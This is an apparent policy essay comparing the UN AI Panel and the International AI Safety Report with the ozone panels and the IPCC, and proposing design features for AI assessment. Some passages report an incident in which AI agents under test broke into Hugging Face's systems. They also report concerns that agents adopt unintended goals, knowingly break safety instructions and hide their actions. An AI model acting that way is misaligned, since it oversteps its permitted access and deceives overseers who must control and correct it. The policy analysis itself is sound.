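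The members first met in March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They then wrote a preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published it on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones.

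The Panel also listed questions it could not yet answer with confidence, including whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, how AI will change employment, and how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons.

Members timed the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 30 members planned to attend, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The Dialogue lasts two days at most. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, and the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules.

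The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, dealt with an incident in July in which AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing at OpenAI. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The Panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Its members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

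No second brief seems to have appeared by December 2026. The first comprehensive report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in 2027. According to the Panel's page on its *Preliminary Report*, the occasion will be the next Dialogue, in New York in May.

### Compared with the ozone panels and the IPCC

| | Ozone panels | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
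|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Treaty parties, often with a deadline | Member governments, years ahead | The chair and writers, within a subject governments agreed | The members, within a very broad mandate |
| Options for governments | Effects of particular controls, and feasible dates | Size and cost of about forty measures | Evidence on how well safeguards work | General types of policy |
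| Industry's part | Company engineers help write TEAP's reports | Few authors | Companies comment on drafts | Four of the 40 members work for large US technology firms |
| Who settles the text | The panels | Governments approve the summaries | The chair and writers | The members |
| Speed | Every four years; within a year on request | Every five to seven years | About every year, with shorter updates | Every year, with briefs in between |

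Both AI bodies are closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC in who controls the text, and they report faster than either. They differ from the ozone panels most in the questions they address and the options they cover.

Neither body has estimated what a particular rule would achieve, such as how much mandatory testing before release would reduce the chance of a serious accident. The main obstacle is a lack of evidence. The UN AI Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company promises, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. It plans a brief on the subject.

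The Panel has also gone a little beyond describing evidence. In its preliminary report, it called for "more sustained processes" to bring AI developers, governments and scientists together, and described a UN platform as "one promising option". The suggestion is mild, but it came from a UN body and favoured a larger role for the UN, five months after the United States had objected to the UN's role.

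The preliminary report relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. Its references include the risk policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an Anthropic technical report on one of its models. TEAP's committees could question engineers from rival firms in private, whereas these assessors mostly work from documents the firms wrote about themselves.

Independent tests of unreleased models could fill part of this gap, but testers' access depends on governments as well as companies. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The International AI Safety Report draws on published tests, so a block like this also limits the evidence available to it.

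*Independence.* Governments disagreed over how independent the UN AI Panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the procedures open.

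The Panel's preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of its members, who need not endorse every point, and a reader cannot tell which claims some of them doubted. By comparison, ozone scientists spend a week together arguing through their executive summary, and TEAP has printed dissenting views. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the procedures.

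Publishing quickly has also reduced checking. The members describe the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of that consultation comes after publication. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Lighter scrutiny may be reasonable for a brief on an incident two months old, but the brief's claims about how agents develop goals are contested enough to need outside review.

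### Two bodies with one chair

Bengio leads both the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, and several other Panel members, including Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, had also advised the Report. The Panel's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report for the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

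The overlap also means that an objection to Bengio affects both bodies. On 13 October he joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. Panel members serve as individuals, so he was free to sign. But both bodies he chairs promise not to recommend policy, and a government that dislikes their findings can now cite the letter as evidence of his preferences. This weakens their credibility, at least among audiences that were already doubtful.

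### How governments and companies have responded

Nobody has surveyed these audiences about the two bodies' salience, credibility and legitimacy in the way the framework would require, but the audiences' votes, speeches and actions allow some provisional judgements.

**The United States.** The current American government does not consider the UN AI Panel sufficiently legitimate. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the American position that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She did not dispute the experts' competence, and two of the 40 are American, so credibility was not the stated problem.

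The International AI Safety Report is not a UN project, so the objection to the UN does not apply to it, but it has lost American support too. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the 2025 report. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second report, which Bengio confirmed. Both bodies also have limited relevance in Washington, because most of the companies that build the leading models are American and the government can question them directly.

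The US government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, described in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Under the accord, each company should have an outside party assess its safety practices and report to a committee of the company's own board. An international assessor might learn nothing from this unless the companies published the results.

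**China.** China voted for the Panel and has two members on it, so the Panel's legitimacy seems to be less of a problem there. In February China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) as a "core issue". The Panel's first brief was instead about loss of control, which suggests that China may find the annual report more salient than the briefs. There is little evidence about whether China finds the Panel credible. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covers the report without criticism and quotes both co-chairs' warnings, including Bengio's statement that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. China also took part in the International AI Safety Report, as a signatory at Bletchley and through a nominee to the advisory panel.

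EU governments have been the Panel's steadiest supporters. They pressed for scientific independence during the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and in February they called independence "essential to its legitimacy". Both bodies do well on independence, although the four members employed by technology companies are a weak point.

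Salience is less certain because the EU already has a law, the AI Act, and a regulator to enforce it. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts who can alert the regulator to a dangerous model. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. An international report could still influence how the regulator applies the law, but the EU needs one less than countries with no rules do.

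The Group of 77 (2026), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list of members. The bloc had lost the argument over a formal channel for governments, but it won geographical balance, which the International AI Safety Report cannot match. Only about 30 countries, three of them in Africa, had nominees on that report's advisory panel, and governments without a nominee have little reason to see the process as their own.

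The UN AI Panel's subject matter also fits these countries better. The preliminary report shows how concentrated AI is, with the United States holding about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. It also describes harm that a report on the most advanced systems might leave out. A machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, told patients that the intravenous antibiotics they had received were insecticides.

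These governments differ in their support for the Panel. Paraguay voted against it and Tunisia abstained. Many of them want money and computing capacity more than assessments. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley called for investment in local infrastructure, data and training. The Panel can document that need but has no funds to meet it.

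**The AI companies.** Companies have taken part in ways that demand little of them. Some of their employees sit on the UN AI Panel, and companies have commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Oweke doubts that the Panel can be fully independent of large technology firms, because critics have accused some of them of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. This weakens the Panel's legitimacy with outsiders rather than with the companies.

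The two bodies' findings probably have low salience for companies, because they don't lead to rules that companies must follow. The White House accord deals with companies more directly. Its signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this may protect them from antitrust claims, which have already been brought against four AI companies. TEAP offered its members similar protection, but it existed to advise governments, whereas the accord's meetings will serve the companies' own standards. Neither assessment body has a part in those meetings.

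Credibility with AI researchers is mixed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the October letter and has argued that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The Panel's brief partly supports this explanation, attributing the incident to poor cybersecurity as well as training methods, so the disagreement is about how much more the incident revealed.

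### No question with a date

Neither body yet answers a specific question by a set date for governments that must then make a decision. The International AI Safety Report comes out just before summits, but summits produce declarations. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain, which had commissioned the report, and the United States declined to sign the statement. No commitment or vote depended on the report's findings.

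The UN AI Panel has more formal contact with governments. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and EU countries used the June session to congratulate them, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026). The members have also written that they are "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which would allow something like a decision request, but no government is known to have made one.

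Demand for international rules has grown since then. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres, speaking in Barbados, asked governments to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. If governments took up the proposal, they would have to decide which incidents companies must report and who may inspect models, and the Panel could advise on both.

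For now, the timetable in resolution 79/325 leads only to further discussion. After the New York Dialogue in May 2027, its co-chairs will try to reach "common understandings" on priorities to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that begins that September. The only decision the resolution mentions for that review is whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

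## Which design features would suit an AI assessment body

Proposals for an international body to assess AI mostly take the IPCC as their model. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of this literature, counts 49 proposals for new institutions, based on seven existing types. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that scholars draw on, including the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN, the UN's civil aviation organisation and arms control agreements, but not the ozone panels.

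The ozone panels have several features that the IPCC lacks. Each depended on particular conditions, so an AI body could adopt some now, others only in a reduced form, and at least one hardly at all.

### Published proposals

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article on the website of the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, calls for an independent, expert-led body to tell governments what AI systems can do and make evidence-based predictions about what is coming. When the British government announced an advisory panel on this model at Bletchley, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, responded with *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*.

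*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, run pilot projects based on the IPCC's process. It notes that each of the IPCC's six main reports had close ties to high-level climate policy. A conference could gather researchers quickly, but no governments would be waiting for the results.

The most detailed proposal came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body can do everything governments want. Broad participation wins political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which companies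 keep to themselves.

They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce one every few years on a wide range of AI issues, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments would have little say in this second report beyond, for example, endorsing its list of questions. The candidates to host it were the OECD, the International Science Council and a network of government AI safety institutes.

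One paper warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The General Assembly chose something close to this a year later, so governments still have no process for working through the findings together.

Recent papers that mention the Montreal Protocol mostly draw lessons from the treaty rather than from its expert panels. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes part of the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the treaty's withdrawal terms, which no country has used. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a 2025 UN University policy brief on scientific panels by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, mentions ozone only in passing.

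### Questions from people who have to decide

The ozone parties still use decision requests routinely. At their 2023 meeting, they asked TEAP for updates on short-lived substances, feedstocks and carbon tetrachloride, all due at the following year's working group meeting, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates were still relying on TEAP's experts at the July 2025 session.

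This works only if the people asking have a decision to make and the power to make it. Nobody meets that condition globally for AI. Guterres opened the Barbados summit by calling for a framework within a year (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026), but by its close he was asking governments only to "begin discussions" on one (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

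The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and will have to decide how strictly to interpret them. Governments drafting their own AI laws also have to make choices, often with few technical staff. They could put questions to the UN AI Panel, whose members have offered to take on tasks from governments.

Requests would make the Panel's work much more salient. The main risk would be to legitimacy, because if most of the questions came from the EU, other countries might see the Panel as its consultant. Credibility could also suffer if a government worded its question to get the answer it wanted.

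The Panel could reduce both problems by accepting requests only from groups of governments that span more than one region, publishing every request, and explaining any it declined. It should also keep some capacity for subjects that no government has raised. The National Research Council recommends a guidance document for every assessment that states the decision the assessment should inform, its deadline, its audience and its budget. Such a document would suit a decision request well, since a group of governments could easily ask for more than it was willing to pay for.

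### Whether companies would share what they know

Parson's three conditions for TEAP's success were a technical problem of the right size, experts with overlapping knowledge but opposing interests, and private benefits large enough to attract companies but not so large that they would fight over the result.

Many problems in AI are hard for one company to solve but narrow enough for twenty engineers to discuss, such as how to keep an agent inside a test environment, how to protect a model from theft, and how to test a model that can recognise when it is being tested. "How dangerous is AI?" is far too broad a question for such a group.

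Finding experts with opposing interests would be harder. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and all have reason to say that a new duty is impractical. According to The Brussels Times, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. But this disagreement doesn't guarantee that engineers will challenge each other's technical claims, and a company that favours a slowdown may also hope that rules will hold back its rivals.

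Members from outside the AI developers would give the group a better balance. Banks, hospitals and software firms suffer losses if a model fails, insurers price that risk, and testing companies would gain business from a testing rule. Their engineers know less about how companies train models but a good deal about how models fail in use. Without them, an AI group could end up with no opposing side, like the methyl bromide committee.

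**Binding rules.** Parson's most important condition was that companies needed help to obey the law, and AI companies now face some binding rules:

- The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce those rules since August 2026. For the most capable models, developers must test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.
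- California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

These laws give companies a weaker motive than the 1987 treaty did. A factory that had to halve its CFC use needed new technology, but a company can meet much of the California law by publishing a document and following it. Companies also have some reason to think that state rules may not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House accord is voluntary.

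The EU duties are a stronger incentive because American developers want to sell in Europe. Parson wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that an ozone-style assessment of climate technology could begin without the United States. Companies in countries with high emission prices would have reason to cooperate, and American multinationals operating there might join them. He thought modest rules could start the process if companies expected stricter ones to follow.

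The EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to bring in independent outside testers for their riskiest models but excuses a developer that has searched for a qualified tester and failed to find one. Governments and companies therefore have a reason to find out how many qualified testers exist.

Parson left gas turbines and solar cells out of his proposal. The equivalent in AI is how to train a more capable model. Rival companies guard their training methods, data and unreleased results, and promising them confidentiality is unlikely to change that.

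AI companies have less to lose by sharing some safety methods, such as how they contain agents during tests or how an intruder got past their defences. But a safety method could become a selling point, and companies may fear that regulators or people suing them will use whatever they disclose against them. Parson also describes industries with a few large producers, where the first company to adopt a costly measure loses business but all of them could adopt it together at little cost. Testing before release may work like this, since a company that delays a model for six weeks worries mainly about rivals that don't delay theirs.

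Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, recommends a neutral centre where companies can quickly share information about risks, like those some industries already use for cyberattacks. Either would be easier to set up than TEAP's private meetings, but neither would let outsiders question a company's engineers the way other members of TEAP could.

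An AI body could reasonably try one or two working groups on testing and containment, with developers in a minority. The UN AI Panel cannot protect companies from competition law, so the governments that host the groups would have to. Parson suggested that the climate groups he proposed could advise an official body but publish their reports directly. The same arrangement would let the UN AI Panel use a group's findings without Panel members putting their names to work done in private.

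The group would gain salience because its findings would deal with what companies can do. It would lose some credibility with outsiders who distrust technology companies, and some legitimacy with countries that have few engineers to send. The Center for Global Development's *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, written for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, treats participation by poorer countries as one of two priorities when a new body is forming. An AI working group would have to fund that participation from the start.

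### Looking for a yardstick

Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), the ozone panels' single number, was useful to negotiators because scientists could calculate how a control would change it, its meaning stayed the same for decades, and measuring chlorine does not change how it behaves.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks used to test AI models, soon become less informative. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, the best GPT-4 setup in the original study answered 39 percent correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI reported about 78 percent for its o1 model. Once most models score near the top, a benchmark no longer shows which is more capable, and newer models may also have seen the answers during training.

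**Time horizons.** METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This time horizon has no upper limit, and officials can understand it without knowing the test. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards the end. But the tasks are mostly in software, and METR must keep paying experts to carry out longer ones for comparison. The measure also does not cover safeguards, so it would not change if every government required incident reports.

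**Computing power.** The AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Regulators can add up computing power across companies. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, so a few governments could measure most of it if they cooperated. Computing power would be the natural unit for a treaty that capped training, but it is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount.

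**Resistance to attack.** Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to get round the safeguards that stop a model helping with biological weapons. In December 2025 it reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between two models released about six months apart. This measure is closer to what EESC did, because it changes when safeguards improve. But it also depends on who is attacking and which tricks have become public, and it covers only one kind of misuse.

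The brief on the Hugging Face incident from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests that one number would not be enough to measure the risk of loss of control. According to the panel's press release, three conditions came together: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. An assessor would need a separate measure for each, and nobody knows how to combine them into a probability of harm.

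No AI measure could therefore serve the same purpose as EESC in late 2026. A small set of indicators would be more realistic. Outside testers could run old and new models on the same tasks every year and keep some tasks secret. When a benchmark became too easy, they could run the same models on it and on its replacement to link the two sets of scores. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the goods in a consumer price index.

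A common set of tasks would make companies' claims easier to compare, which should help credibility. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that governments agree on a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and WAM reports that Guterres has asked for common terminology. The choice of tasks would also affect legitimacy. If most were in English and about software, the indicators would miss failures like the Tigrinya mistranslation.

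### A constructed request

Dated options don't need a metric as good as EESC. TEAP's scenarios depended mainly on estimates of how quickly an industry could change. The example below shows how an AI working group could answer in the same form. The example and all its figures are invented.

Suppose that in January 2027 the European Commission and several governments drafting AI laws send the UN AI Panel a request about a rule they are considering. The rule would require every developer of a highly capable general-purpose model to let independent testers examine the model before each release, with its safeguards both on and off, and to publish a summary of the results. They ask by what date developers could meet each of three versions of the rule, and what would have to happen first. They want an answer by the end of June.

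The Panel sets up a group of 20:

- six engineers from competing developers, at most one from each company, including a Chinese company and one that lets anyone download its models;
- five people from organisations that rely on AI models, such as a bank, a hospital group and an insurer;
- four people from testing organisations and government institutes;
- three academic researchers;
- two people who have run licensing schemes for test laboratories in other industries.

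Developers may exaggerate how long testing takes, and testing organisations may exaggerate how much they can do. The people who rely on models want them to be safe but also want new versions quickly, so they have reason to question both claims. One co-chair comes from a testing organisation and the other from a company that uses models.

The group finds that the main limit is the number of qualified testers. It assumes that 12 developers each release one main model and three updates a year, for a total of 48 releases. A test needs a team of ten, and each tester works 46 weeks a year. There are 32 qualified testers now, and training can add 15 a year.

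| Version of the rule | Work each year | Testers needed | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of testing for every release | 1,440 person-weeks | 31 | July 2027 |
| Six weeks for main models, three for updates | 1,800 person-weeks | 39 | January 2028 |
| Six weeks for every release | 2,880 person-weeks | 63 | Summer 2029 |

The third date, for example, allows about two years to train the 31 extra testers the rule would need. The group also reports how the dates depend on its assumptions. If developers released twice as many models, even the first version would need 63 testers, and developers could not meet it until 2029.

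The body would include in its answer any dissenting views and a list of cases where testing might be impossible, such as an urgent security fix. It would not advise governments to adopt the rule or promise that six weeks of testing would catch every dangerous ability. A government could choose the second version with a later date for small companies, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol chose their own option between TEAP's scenarios in 2007.

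The most sensitive figure would be the number of planned releases, because companies do not want rivals to know their schedules and competition authorities may object if they share them. Each developer could send its figure to an intermediary that passes on only the total.

Engineers can give answers like this only if a rule is specific enough for them to judge. They could not estimate a date for meeting a call for "safe and trustworthy AI". A feasibility estimate is also weaker than the science panel's figures, because it does not show how much harm a rule would prevent. But with such an estimate, a government or company would find it much harder to call a rule impossible without saying what was missing.

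### Who controls the text

The writers already have the final say over the reports in both AI bodies, as they do in the ozone panels, which give the parties what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin in 2023 called "non-negotiated scientific assessments". The ozone parties vote later, but governments have no such vote on AI. Governments have tolerated independent authors partly because the AI reports do not yet commit anyone to anything, and they may become less tolerant if countries start to base laws on the reports.

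The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting panel members settle points by a large majority vote instead of requiring consensus. It argued that the panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority.

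Voting would stop one member from blocking a finding, but when the vote is about evidence, readers also want to know why the minority disagreed and how much its members know about the subject. The UN AI Panel could already adopt TEAP's practice of printing dissenting views. On contested claims, such as whether current training methods give agents goals of their own, it could also publish how many members agreed.

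Oweke points out in a Council on Foreign Relations article that a plenary of governments sets the IPCC's rules, while the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the Panel's rules and then apply them. Publishing rules on evidence, review and dissent would take little effort and would help the Panel's credibility and legitimacy. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so the Panel has only a few months to adopt these rules before they matter most.

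The IPCC has governments approve its summaries line by line, which works only when there is time and all the governments want the result enough to compromise. Neither condition holds for AI. A summary that took years to prepare and a week to negotiate would describe models that companies had already replaced. The United States voted against the AI Panel's membership and would probably use an approval session to remove whatever it disliked, if it attended.

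Approval would still add legitimacy, which is why Pouget and colleagues wanted it. They also think the negotiation has political value, because the officials who take part bring the findings into their other work. Governments can disown even a large assessment. Velasco and colleagues cite an international assessment of agriculture from 2005 to 2008. More than 400 experts worked on it, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

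The UN has had a lighter arrangement since 1955, when the General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts but do not approve the text. The Assembly acknowledges the reports in a resolution, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use them to set safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think that separating assessment from regulation has protected the committee's credibility for almost seventy years.

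Pouget and colleagues doubt that the arrangement would suit AI, because radiation science changes slowly, and the committee avoids economic questions and has members from only 31 countries. These are good reasons not to copy the committee's membership or pace, but they matter less for how it deals with governments. The UN AI Panel could invite written comments from every government on a late draft, publish them with the authors' replies, and ask the Assembly to take note of the report, without giving governments a veto.

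### Short reports

Short reports are the easiest feature to adopt, and both AI bodies have begun producing them. A brief needs a narrow subject, a small team and some recent evidence, all of which are plentiful in AI. According to Velasco and colleagues, a UN group of 15 to 20 experts on marine pollution meets quickly when a new threat appears, and UNEP's panel on natural resources produces some of its reports in less than a year.

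Publishing quickly reduces a panel's credibility. The UN AI Panel published its first brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The brief limits the damage by separating what the Hugging Face incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, so readers can accept the first part without the second.

The Panel could send each brief to outside reviewers on the day it comes out and publish a corrected version within about three months. A mistake would circulate for weeks, but the correction would reach the same readers. Too many briefs would tire out 40 people who have other jobs, and the National Research Council says organisers should weigh the time that assessments take from scientists. The Panel might sensibly limit itself to two or three briefs a year, with at least one answering a government's question.

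### Objections

The most serious objection is that there is no AI treaty, so a working group could propose well-chosen dates that nobody had to meet. There is no complete answer to this objection.

One partial answer is for a regulator with real powers to take the parties' place. The European Commission or a national parliament could use the constructed answer above without a treaty. The result would bind only companies that sell in those markets, but they include most of the largest developers outside China. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed in a video message that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX.

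An assessment can also come before a treaty, as the 1985 ozone assessment did. That year governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research and left specific restrictions to later agreements, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests a similar structure for AI, with one framework document and annexes that governments could negotiate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Under either approach, governments could write decision requests into the first text, as they wrote regular reviews into the Montreal Protocol.

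*AI is too different from ozone.* *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives to the banned chemicals, and money and technology for developing countries. It adds that AI is developing faster than climate change, involves more varied groups and has more immediate effects on competition. Experts also disagree far more about AI's dangers than ozone scientists did about CFCs by 1987.

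The objection is sound against any plan to phase out AI systems as governments phased out CFCs, but weaker against asking an assessment body narrow technical questions. Engineers who disagree about whether AI could escape human control can still agree on how many testers exist, or how long it takes to isolate a test environment from the internet. Their answers would not settle the larger dispute, and governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

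*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that participants in its workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but worried about pressure from developers and governments with an interest in low estimates of risk. Bringing company engineers into working groups would increase the pressure from developers.

This is a reason to limit companies' role rather than exclude them. They could help assess how and when developers could meet a rule, while independent scientists controlled the findings about how dangerous a model is. TEAP and the science panel divided the work in a similar way. The division would be less clear for AI because the company that built a model often holds the best evidence about its dangers. Giving independent testers a legal right of access would reduce the dependence on companies, but few governments have done so.
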